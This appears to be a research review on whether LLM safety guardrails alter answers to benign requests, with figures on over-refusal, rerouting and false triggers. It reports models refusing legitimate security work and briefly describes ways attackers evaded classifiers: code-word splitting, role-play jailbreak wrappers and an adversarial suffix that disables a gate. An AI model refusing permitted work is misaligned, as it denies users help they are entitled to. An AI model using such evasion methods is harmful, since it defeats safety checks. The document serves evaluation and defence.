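Under greedy decoding, the position of the first changed token is a useful measure for a developer who can see only the text. An always-on guardrail may change nearly every long answer somewhere, so the share of changed answers would be close to 100% whether the edit is gentle or strong, but the first change would usually come later with a gentle edit.

Dividing the number of answers that differ by the total number of tokens compared is better than averaging the positions of the first differences, because the average leaves out answers that never differ. The token count for each answer stops at its first difference, or at the end if there is none. Suppose 20 of 100 answers differ, on average at token 150, and the other 80 match for all 300 tokens. The comparison covers 20 × 150 + 80 × 300 = 27,000 tokens, so the rate is 20/27,000, or about 0.07% per token.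 A repeat control gives a rate of ordinary variation for comparison.

This measure doesn't show how serious a difference is. The first different token could be a harmless synonym or the start of a refusal.

#### Tests on sampled answers

When a system samples without a shared seed, two answers to the same prompt will usually differ even if the guardrail changes nothing. A two-sample test instead checks whether two collections of answers could have come from the same distribution.

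Suppose the base model refuses a benign prompt in 2 of 100 samples and the guarded model refuses it in 9 of 100. If the guardrail had no effect, the 11 refusals would be spread at random over the 200 samples, and at least nine would fall in the guarded group about 3% of the time. This is some evidence of a change, but a developer who tests 1,000 prompts would expect dozens of results this extreme by chance. The developer must therefore either set a stricter threshold or combine the prompts into one test.

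The same idea works for length, a judge's rating or any other number. The developer repeatedly shuffles the "guarded" labels among the answers and records how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the real ones. To look for broader changes in content, a program can convert each answer to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then check whether answers from different models are further apart than answers from the same model.

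A two-sample test can detect only differences in the quantity it measures. If the guardrail makes some answers longer and others shorter, a test of average length may show no difference. If the developer has the models' probabilities, comparing those probabilities directly is more sensitive and needs fewer samples. Two-sample tests are most useful for commercial services that return only text.

### What average scores do better

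None of these measures of distance shows whether an answer got better or worse. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separate the two questions with a formula. If a test has N questions, V of them flip, and a share f of the flips are improvements, then

new score = old score + V(2f − 1)/N

In the example with 80 flips in 1,000 questions, half were improvements, so the score stayed the same. If 60 had been improvements and 20 had been declines, the score would have risen by 40/1,000, or four percentage points, with the same number of flips.

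In tests of 28 compressed versions of one model and 41 of another, a larger KL divergence went with lower scores, mainly because the most heavily compressed versions did badly on everything. Among the versions closest to the original, the correlation between divergence and average score was 0.00 for one model and a statistically insignificant −0.24 for the other. Divergence still correlated with the number of flips, at 0.94 and 0.55.

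Divergence was no better for choosing between answers. For coding problems that only one of two compressed versions had solved, the researchers picked the version whose probabilities were closer to the original model's. This identified the successful version only 42% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Most guardrails change a model's behaviour much less than heavy compression does, so a small divergence is probably just as poor a guide to their effect on quality.

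Average scores can also show improvement. In one of Mitra and Mahmud's tests, a set of 42 questions about following instructions, a new prompt fixed 12 answers and broke 2. If the prompt made no difference, a result at least this good would occur less than 1% of the time. A test for exact identity would have counted all 14 changes as failures.

Developers can run both kinds of test without grading everything twice, because only the changed answers can affect the difference in average quality. Kübler and colleagues show that removing questions on which both models get the same score doesn't weaken the test for a decline. To pick out such questions in advance, they ran the base model ten times with some randomness and discarded the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This removed almost half of a 12,032-question test but kept 1,662 of the 1,864 flips that 8-bit attention caused.

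## What do deployed safeguards do to ordinary requests?

Companies that run guardrails on real traffic usually publish how often the guardrail triggers, not how many answers it changes. The two numbers are close only if the guardrail leaves every answer unchanged when it doesn't trigger. Several commercial designs should nearly meet this condition, because they either block text or send the request to another model.

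### Classifiers that block

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a guardrail that Anthropic developed to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It has two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. The input classifier reads the prompt and can block it. The output classifier estimates, after each token Claude writes, how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

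The researchers trained both classifiers on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted topics (such as high-school chemistry) and forbidden ones (such as purifying restricted chemicals). A version aimed at chemical weapons refused over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also increased compute use by 23.7%.

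Attackers found a weakness in judging the prompt and the answer separately. They could scatter a dangerous question across the functions of a computer program, then have Claude answer in code words, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings". Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. This was harder to fool but cost 50% more, so they put a cheaper check in front of it. The final system works in three steps:

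1. A linear probe computes a score from Claude's own activations at every token. This costs almost nothing. For a 27-billion-parameter model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.
2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. This happened to about 5.5% of traffic.
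3. The system combines the two scores as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier, and refuses if the result is too high.

If the limit is 0, the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the combined score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, so the answer continues. Most escalated exchanges end this way. The system refused 0.05% of all traffic, which is less than 1% of what the probe escalated. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on similar probes for Google's models, traces the idea of a low-compute first filter to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images.

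Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious bypasses per 100,000 attack attempts | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

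They compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported by Sharma and colleagues, which suggests a fall of almost 90%. But their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests, so the fall from that baseline is about a third. Two intermediate systems that were simpler or used less compute refused fewer requests than the final one. The compute figures are also relative to the older classifiers, not to Claude. If those classifiers added about 24% to Claude's compute, as in the 2025 paper, the new ones add a little under 1%.

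The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the classifiers scored real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on them. It covers both harmful and harmless requests, so it should slightly overstate how often ordinary users would be refused. But Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a chemistry teacher might well be refused more often than once in 2,000 requests.

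### Streaming and cut-off answers

A separate classifier that can only block cannot reword an answer. It reads a copy of the text and returns a score, which the server uses to decide whether to release the text or withhold it. The proof for hard gates therefore applies, except that probes can indirectly affect fused operations and classifiers can indirectly affect batching. Neither paper reports comparing released answers with those of an unguarded model.

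Chat services show text while the model is still writing. If a classifier scores tokens in groups of 16, the server can hold back each group until its score arrives, which delays the answer but doesn't change it, or show each token immediately and risk showing up to 16 harmful ones. Mistakes in how the server does this can matter as much as the classifier itself. During Anthropic's tests, a programming error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made it seem that one attacker had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works on most dangerous questions.

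If the classifier wrongly fires at token 300 of an answer, the user gets up to 299 tokens that match the base model's output exactly, and then nothing. The partial answer may still be useful if it is an essay, but a partial program probably won't run. Searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" would miss the cutoff because the text contains no refusal. A test should therefore count cut-off answers as mismatches and record where each one stopped.

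As with other per-token gates, the risk of a false trigger grows with the length of the answer. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens. If one token in a window of 16 scores 8 and the others each score −1, the average is (8 − 15)/16, or about −0.44, so a probe with a threshold of 0 does not trigger.

### Sending the request to another model

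Some companies send flagged requests to a less capable or more cautious model instead of blocking them. This is usually better for a benign user than a refusal, but it makes false triggers harder to count, because the user gets a fluent answer and the refusal rate doesn't change. Nearly every rerouted answer counts as changed under an exact-identity test.

OpenAI began testing a system of this kind in ChatGPT in September 2025. When a message touched on a sensitive subject, such as acute distress, ChatGPT could switch to a different model for that message. OpenAI said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

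OpenAI then applied rerouting to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first OpenAI model to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk level under the company's own framework, and that OpenAI added automated monitoring as a precaution. According to ThreatCluster's *Launch of Cyber Safety Measures for GPT-5.3-Codex Model*, a news summary, high-risk requests go to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might affect developers and security professionals while it calibrated its classifiers, and it offered a trusted access programme for people whose work needs the full model.

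OpenAI applies a different rule to software that calls its models directly. If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, the company may temporarily limit access to the model while it reviews the activity. OpenAI acknowledges that this will occasionally restrict legitimate security work and expects the limits to affect "only a small portion of traffic".

Users of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, have reported many false triggers. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a guide on a blog about the tool, advises them to run a command that shows which model answered, and to report mistakes through the program's feedback function. A later post on the same blog, *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026), collects complaints from May to July 2026. Security professionals, system administrators and game designers had their sessions interrupted or responses hidden. On July 9, an update caused one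 of the checks to treat ordinary uploads of code to private storage as attempts to steal data, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. Complaints show which kinds of work set off the safeguards, but they can't give a rate, because satisfied users don't file reports.

### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos, which only approved organisations can use. An Opus model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead of Fable when Fable's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy Fable's abilities into a rival model. Anthropic said it would tell users each time this happened. It had tuned the classifiers cautiously and expected them to catch some harmless requests, but reported that they triggered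 in less than 5% of sessions.

That figure is a hundred times the 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it is measured per session, which can contain many requests, rather than per request. If each request had an independent 0.05% chance of triggering, a session of 100 requests would have a 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of at least one trigger. Fable's classifiers cover many more topics, so their rate per request is probably higher than 0.05%, but the session figure alone doesn't show by how much.

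In biology, most of the false triggers were deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked rather than delay the model by weeks or months. In August it retrained the classifier, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests but still blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely benign. Questions about lab results or symptoms should now mostly reach Fable, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model.

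Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promises users of its programming tool about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of that reduction comes from a rule change that lets Fable look for software vulnerabilities, rather than from better accuracy. The system card, Anthropic's safety report on the model, acknowledges that its classifiers are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5. The interventions had already lost Anthropic some goodwill. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models says his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of them.

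One of Fable 5's safeguards restricted help with developing frontier language models, at first without notifying users. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted the visible filters as a frustrating but consistent policy and criticised this hidden one. Anthropic then told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and decided to make the restriction visible. Users can't report a false trigger they don't know about. Average scores would also miss an effect on such a small share of requests, but comparing outputs on enough relevant requests could reveal it.

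#### What the scores of the pair show

Since Fable and Mythos share their weights, any real difference between their scores must come from the safeguards. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test. Anthropic notes that when the cybersecurity safeguards intervened, Opus 4.8 completed the task, which probably lowered Fable's score. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) adds that the safeguards intervened on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

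The safeguards could have rerouted far more than 5.1% of the tasks and still produced a gap of only 5.1 points, because the fallback model is capable too. Suppose Mythos would have solved 60% of the rerouted tasks and Opus 4.8 solved 40%. Every 100 reroutings would then mean 20 fewer solved tasks on average, so the safeguards would have had to reroute about a quarter of the test to produce the gap.

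Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) again describes them as the same underlying model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an independent commentary on the system card, likewise says the only difference is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos scored 75.3%. This 0.7-point gap could easily be chance, because Anthropic reported a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model when it ran the test on earlier versions.

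Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes benign triggers but gives no rate for them. "Many queries" on biology and cybersecurity go to less capable models if the safeguards flag them. In most Claude applications, Opus 4.8 handles flagged cybersecurity queries and Opus 5 handles flagged biology queries. Customers who build on the model directly must set up the fallback themselves. Teams can apply for adjusted safeguards if the current ones interfere with their legitimate work.

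#### A direct identity test

Outsiders can rarely test a commercial guardrail for exact identity, because the company sells only the guarded model. Fable and Mythos are an exception. An organisation with access to both could send them the same benign requests, set aside those that triggered a fallback, and compare the remaining answers. If the safeguards do nothing until they trigger, the two sets should differ no more than two runs of Mythos do.

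Four things would complicate the comparison:

- Only vetted organisations can use Mythos, and they may work mainly in the fields where the safeguards trigger most.
- Mythos has safeguards of its own, so the test would compare two levels of protection and miss any change that both make.
- Ordinary servers don't give repeatable answers, so an outsider would have to compare distributions over many samples.
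- Anthropic adds a watermark to the text of models released after August 2, 2026, to help identify AI writing. It says that this has no practical effect on content. Some watermarks work by using a secret key to influence which token the model picks. If Anthropic's does, and the two models had different keys, their texts would differ for a reason unrelated to the safeguards.

Anthropic itself could avoid all four problems by running the shared model on a repeatable server with fixed seeds, once with Fable's safeguards and once with none. It could then publish how many answers matched among the requests that didn't trigger the safeguards.

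No developer appears to have published how often its safeguards leave responses to benign requests exactly unchanged. The closest is Anthropic's claim that Fable 5's performance is "effectively the same" as Mythos 5's in the more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions with no fallback. The design makes this plausible, but the claim is about quality and would still be true if the wording of many answers had changed.

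## What does a guarantee of identical outputs not rule out?

Suppose Anthropic showed that Fable and Mythos give exactly the same answers whenever Fable's safeguards aren't triggered. Users would then know that the safeguards don't change those answers, but not how often the safeguards act on harmless requests or how many dangerous requests get through.

### Small trigger rates add up

If a service receives a million benign requests a day, a false trigger rate of 0.8% exposes 8,000 of them to the intervention. That rate is well below the 4.67% in REACT's main test.

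The risk is higher for agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps and make a new request at each one. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of a false trigger, about 33% of 50-step tasks would have at least one (1 − 0.992⁵⁰), and a single refusal can stop a task.

In practice, triggers probably cluster. A gate that fires on 40% of requests in one field, and never on anything else, would produce the same 0.8% if that field made up 2% of traffic. Only 2% of the 50-step tasks would then trigger the gate, but they would include nearly every task in that field.

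### Who meets the false triggers?

Computer security is one such field. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analysed 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the prompts had a legitimate purpose, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting answers too vague to act on as refusals. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a computer harder to attack) and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. They refused no requests about analysing logs.

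These refusals came from the models themselves, not from a separate gate. But many gates compare a prompt with harmful examples, and the refusals seem to have followed a similar pattern. The models had refused 32.7% of the ten prompts most similar to a refused prompt, compared with 12.3% of the ten most similar to an answered prompt.

A person can reword a refused request, but an agent may fail at the task. If an agent had to analyse some malware and then harden the system, and the two refusals were independent, it would be refused at least once 63% of the time. Explaining that the work is authorised may make refusal more likely. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of the others. When Campbell and colleagues reworded the first group to remove the mention, the rate fell to 13.7%.

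*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested four guardrails on 1,100 high-risk medical questions, on subjects such as overdoses and drug interactions. The guardrails prevented some unsafe answers, but their blocking was brittle and they were weak at giving users safe help instead. The test included no ordinary clinical questions, so it can't show how often the guardrails would block them.

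Whether a filter blocks a prompt can depend as much on the dialect it is written in as on its subject. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested text filters for image generators on the same prompts in several varieties of English. One filter wrongly flagged 15.58% of benign prompts in standard American English, 32.37% in African American English and 43.75% in Chicano English. A description of an unmade bed scored 0.07 for toxicity in the standard version and 0.69 in the African American one, above the threshold of 0.5. A language model had translated the prompts, so they may differ from what speakers of these dialects would write. Random typos that changed the prompts by a similar amount did not explain the rise, and retraining the filter on equal numbers of prompts from each variety removed the gap.

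The effect is sometimes absent or reversed. The same filter flagged about as many prompts in Indian English as in standard English, and fewer in Jamaican English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that language models refused more often when users said they were Black, but less often when users wrote in dialect.

Some apparent gaps between groups also come from the test questions. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), a model used as a hate speech classifier wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. Eight of the 13 errors involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for certain groups. When the researchers compared matched sentences, the excess fell to 3.6 percentage points.

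### Unfamiliar inputs

CAST also misfires on school mathematics with models other than Gemma3-4B. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) fitted CAST to Llama-3.1-8B. The automatic search chose layer 13 and a threshold of 0.25, which separated the harmful and harmless training prompts well, but the gate fired on many ordinary mathematics questions. Accuracy fell from 74.6% to 0.4% on GSM8K and from 31.8% to 1.4% on a set of 500 harder problems. If outputs were unchanged whenever the gate did not fire, it must have fired on at least 74% of the GSM8K questions.

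XSTest, a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, would have given little warning, because the share of prompts the model answered fell only from 93.6% to 87.6%.

ALTSTEER, the researchers' own method, uses a different gate. It measures the cosine similarity between the prompt's activation and a refusal vector at every layer, and fires if the average across layers is positive. With this gate, the model scored 74.3% on GSM8K and 32.2% on the harder problems, both close to the base model's scores. Because decoding was greedy, even these small differences mean that the gate fired on some questions or that the runs weren't fully repeatable.

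In the researchers' test of this gate on Llama-3.1, 95.9% of the prompts that triggered it were harmful. But about 39% of all the test prompts were harmful, a far higher share than an ordinary service would receive. The reported figures imply that the gate fires on 76.5% of harmful prompts and about 2.1% of harmless ones. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a million requests would produce 765 correct triggers and about 21,000 false ones, so only 3.5% of triggers would be correct.

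#### "Unchanged by construction"

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, studied gated steering in several kinds of language model. Their main example was Falcon-Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention. The gate is a linear classifier that, as in CAST, decides once per prompt whether to add a refusal vector throughout the answer.

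The classifier never fired on MMLU or TruthfulQA, so the researchers call the model's capability "unchanged by construction". Accuracy was the same with and without the guardrail, at 47.8% on MMLU and 29.7% on TruthfulQA. They explain in the appendix that this result reflects which prompts the classifier selects, and does not show that the model keeps its abilities when the classifier fires.

Results were very different for harmless requests inside jailbreak templates, the standard text that attackers wrap around a dangerous question. A first version of the classifier fired on 78% of them because it had learned to recognise the template as well as the danger. The researchers then added harmless requests in the same templates to the training data as hard negatives, and the rate fell to zero.

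With two ordinary transformers, the first version of the classifier fired on 100% of the wrapped harmless requests, and the same remedy worked. In a fourth model, Zamba2, the researchers tried the classifier at two places, and at one of them the remedy failed and the rate stayed at 100%. Falcon-Mamba's classifier fired on 21% of OR-Bench's hard prompts. At any of these rates, the guardrail can still leave outputs identical whenever the classifier doesn't fire.

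### A gate that never fires

A gate that never fires would pass any test of output identity on benign requests without providing any protection. Kwon and colleagues came close to this result when they tried stricter thresholds. With Qwen2.5-7B and a threshold of 0.2 instead of zero, the gate fired on at most a handful of harmless prompts, but it caught only 1.0% of harmful ones. It still classified 61% of all prompts correctly because about 61% of them were harmless.

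With another model, RWKV-6, Bosco and Srinivasan found that the classifier fired on every plain harmful prompt but on none of them when they were wrapped in a well-known jailbreak that tells the model to play a character without rules. The outputs of the guarded versions were byte-identical to those of the undefended model, which gave harmful answers to 19% of the prompts. When the gate misses a harmful request, exact identity guarantees that the user gets whatever dangerous answer the base model would have given.

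An attacker can also search for text that switches a gate off. The researchers tried this on a version of the Falcon-Mamba classifier that averaged its score over all the words of a prompt. They found a string that, when added to the end of harmful prompts, reduced the firing rate from 100% to zero, and the share of successful attacks rose from 6.7% to 95.0%. Comparing outputs on benign prompts could not have revealed this weakness. Giving more weight to the most harmful-looking words fixed it.

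### Testing the gate and the intervention separately

A guardrail's protection depends on both of its parts:

P(harm) = P(trigger) × P(harm | trigger) + P(no trigger) × P(harm | no trigger)

Suppose the gate catches 90% of harmful requests, 5% of the steered answers are still harmful, and the base model gives a harmful answer to half of the requests the gate misses. Then the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 9.5%. A perfect intervention would still leave 5%, all from requests the gate misses.

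Bosco and Srinivasan separated the two parts by keeping the classifier and replacing the steering with a fixed refusal message. The table shows their results for Falcon-Mamba.

| Setup | Successful attacks | XSTest prompts refused | OR-Bench hard prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 100% | 2.0% | 32.5% |
| Fixed refusal when the classifier fires | 0% | 2.0% | 47.5% |
| Steering when the classifier fires | 0% | 2.0% | 46.3% |

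Steering gave no more protection than the stock message. Its small advantage on OR-Bench came from the few wrongly flagged prompts that the steered model answered anyway. The researchers acknowledge this and present steering as evidence about how models represent refusal, not as a better defence.

The intervention can also fail when the gate works. In the main experiments, which limited answers to 64 tokens, steering reduced the success rate of one type of attack from 98.0% to 5.0%. With 256 tokens, 17.5% of these attacks succeeded, and only 10.5% of the steered answers were coherent. A fixed refusal doesn't have this problem, because the model writes nothing. With Mistral-7B, steering raised the success rate of a role-play attack from 63.5% to 78.0%, even though the classifier had fired on every harmful prompt.

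A fixed refusal may not be the best response, especially for someone who triggered the gate by mistake. ALTSTEER first steers the model to refuse, then gradually steers it to explain why and suggest a safe alternative. On harmful prompts, the share of Llama-3.1's answers that offered a safe alternative rose from 22.4% to 61.1%, but 18.0% of the alternatives it offered contained harmful details, up from 8.6%. A developer has to weigh these results against each other, and output identity on untriggered requests doesn't help because it would be the same whether the gate triggered a fixed refusal or ALTSTEER.

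### A dangerous request is not a dangerous answer

Even a perfect detector of harmful requests would not predict which answers will be harmful. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two linear classifiers on a model's activations at the end of the prompt. One estimates whether the request is harmful, and the other whether the model's answer will be unsafe.

In their example, a user asks Llama-3.1-8B for a graphic description of domestic violence, and the model refuses. The request classifier correctly gives a score of 0.998, and the answer classifier correctly gives 0.069. A gate that used the request score would act even though the base model already handles the request safely, while a gate that used the answer score would leave the refusal unchanged.

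Given one new request that led to an unsafe answer and one that led to a safe answer, the answer classifier gave the first a higher score 98.3% of the time. Among harmful requests alone, the figure was 97.3%, so the classifier was doing more than recognising dangerous topics. It was less accurate for the other three models, at 88.9% to 93.8%. The labels came from other language models that judged the answers, so any mistakes those judges shared would affect the results.

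A benign request can get a dangerous answer, such as a wrong dose of a medicine. A gate that checks only for harmful requests stays off, and the guarantee ensures that the user receives the wrong answer unchanged.

### Faults that stay and answers that arrive late

More generally, a perfect guardrail preserves all the base model's mistakes on untriggered requests. Falcon-Mamba got 52.2% of the MMLU questions wrong with and without its guardrail. RWKV-6 refused 32.0% of a set of harmless prompts without its guardrail and the same share with it. A developer could accurately report that the guardrail added no refusals, even though the model would still refuse about a third of such prompts.

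A guardrail can also delay an answer without changing its text. A check before the first token delays the whole answer, and a program may time out before receiving it. *Latent Safety Probes* reports one setup in which running the model over the prompt to read its activations took about 1.2% as long as generating an answer and having a second model judge it. If generating and judging an answer takes ten seconds, reading the activations takes about 0.12 seconds, or about six seconds over a 50-step task.

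The delay varies more between requests if the guardrail sends only uncertain cases to the second model. In one simulation, sending 35% of requests to the judges kept 99% of their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The harmless requests among that 35% would get exactly the base model's text, so a test of identical outputs would count them as perfect matches, however long users waited.

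### Later turns

A false trigger can also affect later answers, because the refusal stays in the conversation. If the gate wrongly blocks a nurse's question about the toxic dose of a painkiller, and she then asks "And for a child?", the model has no earlier answer to build on.

In a 20-turn conversation with a false trigger rate of 0.8% per turn, the chance of at least one false trigger is about 15%. If each trigger affects every later turn, about 8% of all turns come at or after a trigger, which is about ten times the trigger rate. The assumption that every later turn is affected is pessimistic, since many follow-up questions don't depend on the earlier answer.

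Earlier turns can also affect the gate. Kwon and colleagues placed a harmless question on a related topic, with the model's answer, before each of 200 harmful requests. The share that triggered their gate fell from 93.0% to 89.5%. They did not test whether an earlier dangerous question makes the gate more likely to fire on a harmless one.

### Which requests are benign?

A false trigger rate depends on who labels the requests. Suppose a gate fires on 20 of 1,000 requests that a developer has labelled benign, a rate of 2%. A stricter reviewer decides that 15 of those 20 were dangerous. The same gate now has a false trigger rate of 5 in 985, or about 0.5%, and the reviewer counts the other 15 as correct detections.

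Security requests are especially hard to label because defenders and attackers often need the same information. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) argues that banning whole topics leads to inconsistent decisions and that a user's stated purpose is a poor guide. It proposes judging the technical content of a request instead. A reviewer would weigh the answer's contribution to an attack, the damage the attack could do and the request's technical complexity against the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users ask for such help.

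This makes the reasons for a decision easier to examine, but two reviewers could still weigh the same factors differently. A hospital might accept more risk than a public chatbot would to answer questions about overdoses. The medical test by Li, Sun and colleagues allows responses between an answer and a refusal, such as a warning or a referral to a doctor, so sorting requests into benign and harmful doesn't capture everything a good system should do.

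Labels for answers can be just as uncertain. One part of *Latent Safety Probes* tested whether models give in to pressure from users. Its three judge models had an average agreement score of 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the judges had a score of 0.80 with each other, but the third had scores of only 0.24 and 0.28 with them.

### Why a narrow guarantee is still useful

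A defender of exact identity can reply that no single test should be expected to answer all these questions, and that this one makes the others easier to answer. The guardrail can directly change the text of a response only when a request triggers it, so people who disagree about what counts as benign need to examine only the triggered requests. A random sample of 400 of these is enough to estimate the share that were benign to within about five percentage points.

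The guarantee also saves work when a developer changes the intervention. If the developer replaces steering with a fixed refusal and leaves the gate unchanged, answers to single requests that don't trigger the gate can't change, so the developer doesn't need to repeat every test of knowledge and mathematics. With an always-on guardrail such as AlphaSteer, any change to the strength of the edit could affect every answer.

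Earlier evaluations of the base model, including those that found faults, remain valid for untriggered requests. They are less help with delays, which need their own measurements, and with harmful requests that the gate misses. Reviewing the triggered requests won't reveal these misses, so the developer has to look for them with prompts already known to be harmful.
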